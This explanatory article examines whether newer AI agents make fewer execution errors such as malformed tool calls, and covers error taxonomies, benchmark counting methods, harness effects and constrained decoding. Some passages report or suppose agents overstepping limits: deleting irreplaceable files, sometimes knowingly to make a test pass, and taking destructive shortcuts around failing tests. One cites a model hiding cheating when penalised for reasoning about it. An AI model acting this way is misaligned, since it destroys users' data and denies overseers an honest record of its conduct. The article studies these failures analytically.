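# The decline of execution errors, such as malformed tool calls, in newer AI agents

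## How an agent acts, and the kinds of error it makes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and chooses again. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the modern form of this design to papers from 2023. Toolformer showed that a language model could learn when and how to call tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and ReAct had the model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations of the results. Agents now write software, work in a computer's terminal and operate web browsers.

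Agents can also make errors that look clumsy, such as calling a tool that does not exist, trying to replace a line that the file does not contain, or clicking just beside the intended button. People often claim that such errors become less common with each generation of models. Judging that claim requires knowing what a single action consists of, because different errors arise at different points between the model's output and its effect on the world.

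### The path of one tool call

A language model only produces text. It never runs anything itself, as *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. To act, the model emits a tool call, a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model responds without a tool call, usually because it has reached its final answer.

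A tool call is text in a format that the model learned in training. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026), an account of a fault in a coding harness called Pi, describes the process. The provider's server merges the conversation and the tool descriptions into one long prompt with special markers. When the model generates a passage in the trained format, the receiving software interprets it as a call. Unless something constrains the output, the model relies on its training to produce the correct format, and it can get it wrong.

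Take an invented example. A user asks an agent to raise a timeout in a program from 30 seconds to 60. The harness offers a tool, `edit_file`, whose schema requires three text fields and permits no others. The model writes these arguments in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```
{
  "path": "config.py",
  "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30",
  "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60"
}
```

The harness first parses the text, turning it into data a program can handle. If the model left out the last quotation mark, the JSON is invalid, so parsing fails and no tool runs.

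The harness then checks the call against the schema. If the model had omitted `old_text`, the harness would return a message that a required field was missing. An invented field, such as `"require_unique": true`, would fail the same check because the schema permits only three fields. Ronacher saw this second error in Pi. Two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, wrote the replacement text and then added fields that were not in Pi's schema. Pi rejected the calls, although the edits in those Ronacher inspected were correct to the byte.

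The tool runs only after the call passes both checks. It searches `config.py` for the exact text `TIMEOUT = 30`. If the file has `TIMEOUT=30`, without the spaces, the tool finds no match and changes nothing, so the edit fails even though the call was well formed.

In each of these cases the harness can return the error message as the result of the call, and the model usually tries again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a Claude model retries an invalid call two or three times, with corrections, before apologising to the user. An error that the agent notices and corrects within the same run is a recovered error. It makes the run slower and more expensive, but a test that checks only the final state of the file will not detect it.

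Some harnesses tolerate more malformed calls than others. Ronacher looked through the published, minified code of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and found that it accepts several alternative names for the same field, repairs broken characters and silently discards unknown fields. The invented `require_unique` field would go unnoticed in such a harness, while Pi would log a rejected call. A developer can also prevent malformed calls with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model generates it. Anthropic states that Claude calls the company's own published tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because its training included thousands of successful runs with those schemas. A count of malformed calls therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

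A schema check also covers only form. Albayaydh and colleagues cite seven tool-use errors from ToolScan, an earlier benchmark. A program can detect four of them: invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. The other three (wrong argument values, too few calls and needless repeats) look like ordinary use of the tool. The same review cites a study in which models tended to fill in a plausible value when a request left out a required detail, instead of asking for the real one. Every field is then present and of the right type. In the timeout example, the model might write `config_test.py` instead of `config.py`. If that file contains the same line, the parser, the schema check and the tool all succeed and the harness reports success, but the program still times out after 30 seconds.

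### The execution errors

An execution error is a failure to carry out an intended step. Six kinds appear repeatedly in the evidence on agents. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example | First sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The call breaks the trained format or the schema | An edit call without `old_text` | The harness returns an error before any tool runs |
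| Invalid action | The call is well formed, but the situation does not allow it | A command to open a file that does not exist | The tool or the operating system returns an error |
| Failed edit | The edit tool runs but cannot apply the change | The text to replace differs from the file by one space | The edit tool reports that it found no match |
| Syntax error in written code | The edit succeeds, but the new code breaks the rules of the programming language | A function without its closing bracket | None, until something compiles or runs the file |
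| Misclick | The click lands somewhere other than the intended element | "Cancel" in place of "Save" | The next screenshot, if the agent reads it correctly |
| Lost context | The agent acts without regard to something from earlier in the run | An edit to the test files, long after the user asked the agent to leave them alone | Often none |

The first two rows follow a distinction in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose codebook lists 88 kinds of agent failure. "Malformed syntax" covers commands and code that will not parse, and "invalid / rejected" covers those that are well formed but impossible in the current context. The distinction matters when judging whether an error was clumsy. A missing bracket is hard to explain as anything but clumsiness, but a command to open a file that does not exist could come from a typing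 error or from a false belief about how the project is organised, and the error message would be the same.

An agent usually sends its code inside a tool call, so either the code or the JSON around it can contain a syntax error while the other is valid.

Nothing like the schema check catches misclicks, because an agent that operates a screen typically responds to a screenshot with a position, and any position on the screen is valid. The closest parallel in the older literature is in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), which gives pointing to the wrong cell as an example of a slip.

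Lost context covers two situations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and in a long run the early messages may no longer fit. Rahman and colleagues use "lost earlier context" for information that disappears in this way. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe agents that lose track of the original task while the relevant text is still in the window. "Forgetting" describes these cases only loosely, because the model still receives the instruction but it no longer affects what the agent does. Rahman and colleagues have a separate category, "constraint drift", for agents that stop applying a constraint or decision from earlier in the run, whatever the reason.

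### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

All six definitions describe what happened but explain little about why. The standard vocabulary for causes comes from research on human error, above all from the psychologist James Reason and his book *Human Error* (1990). The University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error*, a teaching page for medical staff, quotes his definitions. Slips and lapses result from a failure in executing or storing an action sequence, whether or not the plan behind it was good. Mistakes are failures of judgment in choosing the goal or the means to it, whether or not the actions went to plan.

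Reason sets out the same scheme as a series of questions in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book. He asks whether the person intended to act, then whether the actions went as planned, and then whether they achieved what the person wanted. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they went as planned but did not achieve what the person wanted, it is a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who applies the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, since he did exactly what he meant to do. A slip is a failure of action and a lapse is a failure of memory, but both are failures of execution, so "slip" can serve as the name for both.

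After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Reason took up a further category. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter, he finds that the accident involved mistakes by the people who planned the experiment, a slip by an operator who let the reactor's power fall too low, and then a series of conscious departures from the safety procedures. He calls these departures violations, and says that people who commit them usually mean to break the rule but not to cause harm. Some violations happen because the job cannot be done within the rules. British railway shunters were forbidden to stand between moving wagons, but certain couplings could not be joined any other way, and some shunters died doing it. For agents, "deliberate deviation" is a more neutral name for a knowing departure from instructions or rules.

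Investigators can mostly use these categories without deciding whether an agent has intentions in the way a nurse does. They need a record of the aim to compare with the action, and agents often leave one, because many write out their reasoning before acting. Rahman and colleagues include a category for actions that fail to implement the agent's own correct stated intent, which is close to a definition of a slip. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people and language models playing games whose rules they must discover, labels false beliefs about the game, planning errors and execution errors separately in both groups. Its annotators rely on the game's source code, what happened on screen and what the player said or wrote. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from the same tradition of accident research and ask developers to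 keep agents' reasoning and activity logs for investigators.

### One deleted file, four explanations

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and keep anything that cannot be regenerated. When the run ends, `results.csv`, the only copy of some measurements, is gone.

Deleting `results.csv` was a slip if the agent's reasoning named `results_old.csv` as the file to delete but its command named `results.csv`. It was a lapse if the run had gone on for hours and the harness, shortening the conversation to make room, had removed the user's condition that the agent delete only files that could be regenerated. It was a mistake if the agent deleted the file because it had looked at the folder and wrongly concluded that a script could produce the measurements again. It was a violation if the agent's reasoning noted that nothing could regenerate the file and that the user wanted such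 files kept, but the agent deleted it anyway because a faulty row was making a test fail.

Those four examples are invented, but the third resembles a documented case. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. The paper does not use Reason's terms, but the case fits his idea of a mistake because the agent deleted the directory it meant to delete and was wrong about whether that was safe. Other reports are harder to classify. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding assistants, describes agents that find destructive shortcuts around an immediate error such as a failing test, and agents that "drop user constraints", which could mean that they lost track of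 a constraint or that they chose to ignore it.

The size of the damage doesn't help identify the kind of error. Reason observes that the outcome of an error depends mostly on the circumstances and hardly at all on its psychological origin. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is harmless, but a similar slip at the controls of a nuclear plant can contribute to a catastrophe. People still tend to assume that a terrible result must have come from a terrible blunder. The finished work is also a poor guide. According to the spreadsheet study, errors of planning and memory leave few traces in the final file, so an inspector who sees only the file will miss many of them. For an agent, better evidence comes from the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, calls and results. Even the trajectory can be misleading, since Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model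 for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Telling deliberate cheating from error may therefore take tests designed for the purpose.

The claim that clumsy errors are disappearing therefore raises two questions. The first is whether slips, including lapses, have become rarer from one generation of models to the next. The evidence will be uneven, because a program can count the error messages from rejected calls and failed edits, while a misclick or a forgotten instruction may be discovered only when somebody reads the run. The second is whether the studies can tell a slip from a deliberate deviation. Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error have different mechanisms and call for different methods of managing the risk, and this holds for agents too. A stricter schema will stop a call with an invented field, but not a well-formed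 command to delete a file the agent knows it should keep.

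## Comparing model generations on equal terms

To find out whether a newer model makes fewer execution errors than an older one, an evaluator has to decide what to count as an error and what to divide the count by. Depending on these choices, the same trajectories can show errors becoming rarer or more common.

### Three ways to count the same errors

The failure share is the fraction of failed runs that an evaluator attributes to one kind of error. It takes little work to collect because the evaluator reads only the failed runs. The error rate per call is the number of faulty calls divided by the number of all calls, across both successful and failed runs. An evaluator can also calculate the share of runs that contain at least one error, whether or not the agent recovered.

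An old model might fail 80 of 100 tasks, 24 of them because of slips, while a new model fails 20 of the same tasks, 8 of them because of slips. The share of failures caused by slips rises from 30% to 40%, even though the new model fails fewer tasks because of slips. This happens because other failures fall even faster, from 56 to 12. An evaluator could correctly report that slips now cause a larger share of failures, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the new model is more prone to slips.

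Comparing error rates per run is also misleading when the newer agent gets longer tasks, because each extra call is another chance for an error. If each call has a chance *p* of being faulty and the errors are independent, the chance that a run of *n* calls contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, an old agent that gets 5% of its calls wrong and makes 20 calls per task would have an error in 64% of its runs. A new agent that gets only 0.5% of its calls wrong but makes 300 calls per task would have an error in 78%. To match the old agent's 64%, the new agent would need an error rate of about 0.34% per call, nearly fifteen times lower than the old agent's.

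The independence assumption simplifies the calculation, but real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that gets a field name wrong will probably get it wrong again on the next call. The new agent's rate per call would still be 0.5% if all its errors fell in only 20% of its runs. The rate per call doesn't determine the share of runs affected, so an evaluator who cares about both has to measure both. Neither measures how much harm the errors did. A rejected call that the agent repairs on the next turn counts toward both, but not toward the failure share if the run succeeds.

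The claim that execution errors decline with each model generation is about how often they occur across all runs. The share of failures caused by execution errors helps a developer decide what to fix next, but it supports the claim only if the reader also knows how many runs failed and how many there were in total.

### The failure table of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives enough raw counts to try this on real models. In this benchmark, an agent receives a codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to produce a patch that passes the project's tests. The tasks are fairly large, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across about four files. The failure analysis uses the 731 public tasks out of 1,865.

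Every model ran in the same harness, SWE-agent. For the failure analysis, Deng and colleagues used runs with a limit of 50 turns and $2. They gave the last 20 turns of each unsuccessful run to GPT-5, which acted as an AI judge, writing a paragraph of reasoning and then choosing one failure category from a fixed list. They also tried 10 and 40 turns, but the judge's labels agreed best with human labels at 20.

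This procedure misses some errors. If a run contains both a syntax error and a wrong idea about the bug, it is labeled with only one of them. The judge doesn't see a mistake on turn 5 of a 50-turn run unless its effects are still visible on turn 31. GPT-5 also judged its own runs along with those of the other models, and how far such judges agree with people is a separate question.

The table below shows the shares recalculated over all the failures listed for each model. The third column shows how many public tasks the model should have failed, given the solve rate Deng and colleagues report for the same limits.

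| Model | Failed runs listed | Unsolved tasks implied by the solve rate | Failed runs that submitted a patch | Label "syntax error" | Label "tool use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 789 | 695 | 569 (72%) | 209 (26%) | 220 (28%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 706 | 304 (47%) | 148 (23%) | 267 (42%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 712 | 632 | 377 (53%) | 213 (30%) | 280 (39%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 602 | 235 (44%) | 18 (3%) | 26 (5%) |
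| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 565 | 511 (74%) | 160 (23%) | 121 (18%) |
| GPT-5 (high) | 541 | 542 | 147 (27%) | 43 (8%) | 380 (70%) |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, syntax errors fall from 26% to 8% of failures, while tool-use errors rise from 28% to 70%. A writer could cite the first change as evidence that clumsy errors are disappearing, or the second as evidence of the opposite.

The published percentages are hard to use directly. For Opus 4.1, syntax errors are 24.2% of failures in the paper's text but 31.3% in its failure table, which covers only the 511 failed runs that submitted a patch and not the other 178. Dividing the 160 syntax errors by all 689 failures gives 23.2%, close to the 24.2% in the text, which may be based on a slightly different count. The text also names Qwen3 32B as the model with the highest tool error rate, at 42.0%, although GPT-5's rate is far higher when calculated from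 the counts.

The totals don't add up either. GPT-4o is listed with 789 failures, but the public set has only 731 tasks, and with one attempt at each, its 4.9% solve rate implies about 695 failures. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have more failures than their solve rates imply, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 32B have fewer, and only GPT-5's total matches. Duplicate runs might explain the extra failures, and unreadable runs the missing ones, but this is a guess, because neither the table nor the text around it explains the differences. These figures are from the paper as it stood in November 2025, and a later revision may correct them.

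The GPT-5 figures need the most care. The share of failed runs labeled "tool use" rises from 28% for GPT-4o to 70% for GPT-5, but this mostly reflects how often each model failed to submit a patch and is weak evidence of how well it handled its tools. The judge applied "tool use" only to runs that submitted no patch, and "syntax error" only to runs that submitted one. Nearly three quarters of GPT-5's failed runs submitted nothing, and 380 of those 394 were labeled "tool use", as were all 220 of GPT-4o's unsubmitted runs.

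A run can fail to submit because its tool calls went wrong or because it ran out of turns or money. In the main results, for which Deng and colleagues state no cost limit, GPT-5 solves 41.8% of the public tasks, against 25.9% under the $2 limit. Sonnet 4 falls from 42.7% to 17.6%, from just ahead of GPT-5 to well behind. With an effect this large on solve rates, the limit probably also cut off many of the runs counted under "tool use". We can't tell from the counts how many, and Deng and colleagues claim only "potential differences" in GPT-5's tool use.

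The fall in syntax errors holds up better, though its size depends on the denominator. Among failed runs that submitted a patch, syntax errors account for 37% of GPT-4o's failures and 29% of GPT-5's, a modest improvement. But these percentages leave out solved runs, and GPT-5 solved many more tasks. Adding the solved runs, which must also have produced a patch, gives roughly 605 patches for GPT-4o and 336 for GPT-5. About 35% of GPT-4o's patches failed because of syntax errors, compared with 13% of GPT-5's. If these counts are roughly right, the improvement is much larger per patch than among failed runs alone.

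Even this does not establish a trend across generations. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 both belong to the Claude 4 family, but their syntax-error shares are 3% and 23%, a gap as wide as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With one or two models from each generation, it is hard to distinguish differences between generations from differences between individual models.

### What the harness contributes

Deng and colleagues held the harness fixed, but many comparisons between old and new models do not. A developer may test each release in its latest harness, or a reader may compare a 2024 result with one from 2026. Some of the difference then comes from the software around the model.

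In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, measured 38 models from seven families under one small harness they built, called Simple Strands Agent. They ran each model on up to four benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and Deep-SWE. Each model attempted every task of a benchmark five times, which produced 153,990 trajectories in all.

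Their central idea is the "intent-execution gap", the mismatch between what the model intends and what the harness does, and between what happened and what the harness reports to the model. A model may intend to change one occurrence of a function call while the harness silently changes all of them. The harness may also shorten a long output and cut out the failing test the model needed to see. An evaluator who reads only the final patch would probably blame the model in both cases.

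To narrow the gap, Gupta and colleagues made their edit tool strict. It rejects an edit if the text to replace covers only part of a line or occurs more than once, and returns an explanation so that the model can try again. This tool will record more failed edits than a lenient one but let through fewer unintended changes, so a model could appear more error-prone in the better harness.

They also found that model families differ in the tools and prompts they handle well, which they attribute to training:

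- GPT models prefer to edit files with a patch command in a particular format.
- Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing, and better when the harness split the same functions into separate tools. It also had trouble telling line numbers apart from the text of the file.
- Claude models struck a better balance between reasoning and action when the prompt set a target such as 50 or more tool calls. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok often issued empty tool calls until they reached the number.

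If an evaluator had given all three families the Claude prompt, that choice would have caused Gemini and Grok to make many meaningless calls. Grok 4.20 also uses many different names for the arguments that select a range of lines, and the file-reading tool that Gupta and colleagues wrote for it accepts them, much as Claude Code accepts alternative field names.

With these adaptations, the single harness matched the published score within the margin of error in 44 of the 66 cases where one existed, and beat it in 17. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench Pro, where the public task files contain the project's later history, which may include hints about the fix. The result suggests that one harness can serve very different models without holding many of them back. Because the harness uses different tools and prompts for each model family, though, it is a good basis for comparing what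 models can achieve but a weaker one for comparing how often they get a given schema wrong.

The software that serves the model can matter as much as the harness. When Gupta and colleagues first ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it solved 42% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 62% in its release documentation. The logs contained empty tool calls and calls to tools that did not exist. At a high sampling temperature, which makes output more random, the model sometimes misplaced a special marker around its tool calls. The server then passed on the broken call as normal, for example with a stray marker attached to the tool's name. In one run the model tried to read part of a file, received an error about an invalid tool name, concluded that it had misused the tool, retried without success and gave up. The fix made the server report a broken output as an error, so that the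 harness could request a new one before the mistake entered the conversation. The solve rate then rose to 64.64%.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the fault to the server, because the parsing errors disappeared with a corrected version. That explains the lost score, but the model also made a kind of error by misplacing the markers. After the fix, the harness catches that error and queries the model again, and the error does not appear in the agent's record. A later evaluator who counted malformed calls in those trajectories would find none, and could easily credit the model for a repair that happened outside it.

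Results on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro show how much the setup can matter. Deng and colleagues report 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.2% for gpt-oss-120b, while Gupta and colleagues report 44.3% and 43.6%. The gap between the two models is 26 points in one study and less than one in the other. The harness, the serving software and possibly the budget all differed, so the numbers do not say which of them was responsible. (The 16.2% also appears in the results under the $2 limit, but beside the smaller gpt-oss-20b, so one of the labels may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues measured 39.7% for the smaller model, so a large discrepancy remains either way.)

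Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, changing one part of a harness at a time. They ran Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench 2.1, comparing 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness setting. In one comparison, the agent had either the command line (bash) alone or the command line plus ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files.

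Mistral solved 68.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with the ready-made tools and 45.4% with the command line alone. An AI judge read the failed runs and chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong in each. With the ready-made tools, 16.0% of the 157 failed runs (about 25) had gone wrong at "file localization", which means that the agent never opened or edited the file that needed changing. With the command line alone, 41.4% of the 273 failed runs (about 113) had gone wrong at that stage. Nearly a third of the command-line runs ended without any edit to the source code, compared with 1.2% of the runs with the ready-made tools.

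Failing to find the right file looks more like poor judgment than clumsiness, so an evaluator who saw only these labels might conclude that the model had misunderstood the codebase. But only the interface had changed, so the model's weights cannot explain the difference. A harness can therefore affect the number of apparent mistakes in judgment as well as the number of slips in execution.

The same comparison gives a real example of a share falling while the count rises. Without the ready-made tools, the share of Mistral's failures that went wrong at the patch itself fell from 60.3% to 45.4%, but the number of such failures rose from about 94 to 124. Judged by the share alone, Mistral would seem to have become better at writing patches, even though it lost 23 points without the tools.

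Other models reacted differently. With the command line alone, the largest Nemotron improved slightly, from 65.8% to 69.4%, and cost about half as much per task. Mistral leads it by almost three points with the ready-made tools but trails it by 24 with the command line alone. The smallest Nemotron did badly without the tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after it called tools that the harness did not offer, apparently falling back on calls it had learned in training, and its average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. These calls are clearly execution errors under the definitions used for agents, and most of them came from a change in the harness.

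Fan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The ready-made tools came with their own instructions, checks that refuse to edit a file the agent has not read, and an automatic search for errors after each edit to a Python file, so the study measures the effect of the whole bundle. They ran each setting only once per task. Mistral's 23-point drop on SWE-Bench Verified is far too large to be chance, but its gain of almost seven points on Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks, is not statistically significant. The study covers only four models, so the size of the effect for others is unknown. Still, it shows that a harness can change the solve rate and the mix of failures by more than many model upgrades would.

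### A checklist for a fair comparison

Before accepting that one generation makes fewer execution errors than another, a reader can check the following.

- Did both models attempt the same tasks, and do the totals add up? Solved and failed runs should sum to the number of attempts, which is where the GPT-4o figures go wrong. Several attempts per task help to separate a trend from luck. The tasks should also be free of leaked answers. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the project history in SWE-Bench Pro's public files raises some models' scores by up to 6.9%.

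- Did both models use the same harness and serving software? If the evaluator adapted the tools to each model, the comparison shows what each can do in a suitable setting. If she gave both an identical interface, it shows how they cope with that interface, and the result may favour the model whose training resembles it. Either can be fair, but she should say which it is, and whether the software repairs or retries faulty calls before anyone counts them.

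- Did both models have the same budget of turns, money, time and context? For Terminal-Bench 2, Gupta and colleagues found that lifting the memory and time limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. In the study by Fan and colleagues, 79% of SWE-Bench Verified runs overflowed a context window of 32,000 tokens when the harness did nothing to shorten the conversation, and 9% overflowed one of 128,000. Equal limits can still affect models unequally, because one may use more tokens per turn, so runs that hit a limit need a category of their own.

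- Do the error labels mean the same thing for both models? Deng and colleagues asked for one label based on the last 20 turns, and Fan and colleagues asked for the earliest stage that failed, so the same run could easily get different labels from the two. The meaning of "error" needs the same care. A text search that finds nothing can return an error code although the agent did nothing wrong, and Gupta and colleagues set such cases apart from real tool errors. If the evaluator also publishes the raw number of errors, calls, runs and failures, readers can calculate the failure share, the rate per call or the rate per run for themselves.

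## Counting malformed tool calls

Malformed calls are the easiest execution errors to count, because a program can find them without interpreting the task. It needs only the text of the call and the schemas of the available tools, and the harness has both. The code below is a simplified check that takes the text of one call and returns a list of its faults.

```
def faults(text, tools):
    try:
        call = json.loads(text)
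    except ValueError:
        return ["parse failure"]
    schema = tools.get(call.get("name"))
    if schema is None:
        return ["unknown tool"]
    args = call.get("arguments", {})
    found = []
    for field in schema["required"]:
        if field not in args:
            found.append("missing argument: " + field)
    for field, value in args.items():
        if field not in schema["types"]:
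            found.append("invented argument: " + field)
        elif not isinstance(value, schema["types"][field]):
            found.append("wrong type: " + field)
    return found
```

An evaluator can mechanically check every call against its schema, in successful runs as well as failed ones, and divide the number of malformed calls by the total to get an error rate. Anyone with the same logs and schemas will get the same number, whereas labels from AI judges may differ from one judge to the next. This count is the most dependable evidence on whether execution errors are becoming rarer.

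The program has to run on the model's own output, before the harness repairs anything, and like any schema check, it tests only whether calls are well formed.

In practice, malformed calls can be hard to distinguish from invalid actions. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts every failed tool call by the server's error message. Its categories include missing arguments, wrong types and structurally broken requests, all of which the code above would catch. Other categories, such as calls to a tool that the agent has not yet discovered, depend on the state of the environment, so a program needs access to that state as well as the schema to count them.

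### The 2023 baseline

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight interactive environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game and a simulated household. Models at that time wrote their actions as ordinary text in a format set by the prompt, and the harness tried to extract the action from that text. The study recorded how each run ended, with outcomes including "invalid format", where the model did not follow the prescribed format, and "invalid action", where it followed the format but chose an unavailable action or gave wrong parameters.

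| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Ran out of turns or repeated itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
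| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

These error rates are shares of all runs, pooled over the 27 models, not shares of failed runs. The small remainder of runs ran out of context. A run that "ended normally" may still have produced a wrong answer.

More than half of all database runs ended because the model got the format wrong. This is fair evidence that agents were clumsy in 2023, but the database's format check was also strict and gave no second chance. In one example, the prompt asked for a line reading "Action: Operation" followed by a database command. GPT-4 instead explained what an UPDATE statement is, showed its general syntax and said that it would now execute the operation, but never wrote the command. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned certain output patterns in training and fell back on them despite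 the instructions. The same explanation was offered again in 2026 for a very different generation of models.

In the same task, the database returned error messages for faulty queries, and the models could recover from these. Claude 2 forgot the quotation marks that a column name with spaces requires, read the error message, and fixed the query. It then made the same mistake with the table name and fixed that too. A mistake in the query took Claude 2 a turn or two to fix, but one in the wrapper around the query would have ended the run.

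The household environment took the opposite approach. When a model's output did not fit the format, the harness carried out the valid action with the most similar wording, an early case of silent repair. The environment's 0.0% rate of invalid format therefore reflects the harness at least as much as the models.

Fewer runs ended in invalid format for commercial models than for open ones (6.0% against 10.4%), and fewer ended in invalid action (4.6% against 13.6%). Both format figures are below 13.6%, the average invalid format rate in the table when all eight environments count equally, so Liu and colleagues must have combined the environments in some other way. The direction of the difference between commercial and open models is probably more reliable than its size.

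Some of the errors recorded in 2023 may have come from the test harnesses rather than the models. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran several older benchmarks in a common harness that uses structured tool calls instead of free text. On the AgentBench database task, with the original tools and scoring rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Based on the logs, Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fewer parsing failures. Llama 2 70B's score rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although it needed about eight steps per task, compared with about two and a half for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

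In the same harness, four models from 2025 scored between 53.7% and 74.3% on this task. The best of them beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11 points, and Qwen3-235B scored below it. Giving a 2023 model the modern interface therefore removes most of the gap between that model in its 2023 harness and a 2025 model in a modern one.

This conclusion has limits, because the common harness also changed the prompts and error handling, and it did not help everywhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 33.7% to 26.9% on the card game, and Llama 2 70B dropped from 19.0% to zero on web browsing. Zhu and colleagues note that Llama 2 had no training in tool calling and had to produce the required JSON from the prompt alone.

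### The Berkeley leaderboard

The best-known test of tool calling itself is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which gives a model a request and a set of functions and scores the calls it makes. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two versions as having only single-turn tasks, in which the user asks once and the model responds with one call or several in parallel. The third version added multi-turn conversations. The version that Zhu and colleagues used also covers web search and memory.

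The single-turn part of BFCL leaves limited room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues list published scores of 85.8% for Qwen3-30B and 85.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one half of it, compared with 30.0% and 36.3% on the multi-turn part. But the low multi-turn scores are poor evidence about malformed calls. According to Guo and colleagues, BFCL tests the choice of tool, adherence to the schema and the content of the arguments, and a single score cannot distinguish between them.

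Zhu and colleagues' results also include one comparison between successive models of a family in the same harness. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose in four of BFCL's seven categories, including both single-turn ones (79.3% to 83.1%, and 77.6% to 83.0%), but fell in the multi-turn category and the two that test for hallucination. The newer model was modestly better at producing a single correct call, but not at every kind of tool use.

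### How constrained decoding works

A developer can also remove many malformed calls without improving the model. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between those two events:

1. Before generation starts, the software turns the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid.
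2. At each step it works out where in the grammar the text so far has arrived, and which tokens could come next without making a valid ending impossible. Call this set *A*.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It rescales the rest so that they add up to one. A token *t* in *A* with original probability *p*(*t*) now has probability *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in *A*.
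5. It picks a token from the new distribution, updates its position in the grammar and goes back to step 2.

The `edit_file` tool from the earlier example has exactly three fields, all required. Suppose the model has just closed the quotation marks of the third field and gives a probability of 0.7 to a closing brace and 0.3 to a comma. Without the mask, it writes a comma three times in ten and then has to add a fourth field that the tool doesn't have. With the mask, the comma is not in *A*, so the brace gets all the probability and the call ends correctly. If the model would otherwise close the object after only two fields, the mask blocks the brace and forces a comma, so the model has to write the missing field.

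As long as the model finishes writing, the result parses, contains every required field and no others, and has values of the right types. The software can also restrict a field to a fixed list of values.

The mask does not ensure that the content is right. When it forces the model to fill in a field the model would have left out, the model may guess. This can turn a missing argument, which any harness would catch, into a wrong value that no schema check will catch. The mask also can't make the model choose the right tool, and the JSON will still be broken if the output hits its length limit partway through.

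The software also has to know when a call begins. Ronacher describes the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, in which the model writes a marker before the JSON so that the software can switch on the JSON constraint at that point. However, this constraint does not prevent the model from misplacing the markers around the call, as gpt-oss-120b sometimes did in the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

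Ronacher notes that constrained decoding can reduce output quality, which made him sceptical of it in the past. Providers may also limit it. Anthropic's version, strict mode, rejects tool definitions above a certain complexity.

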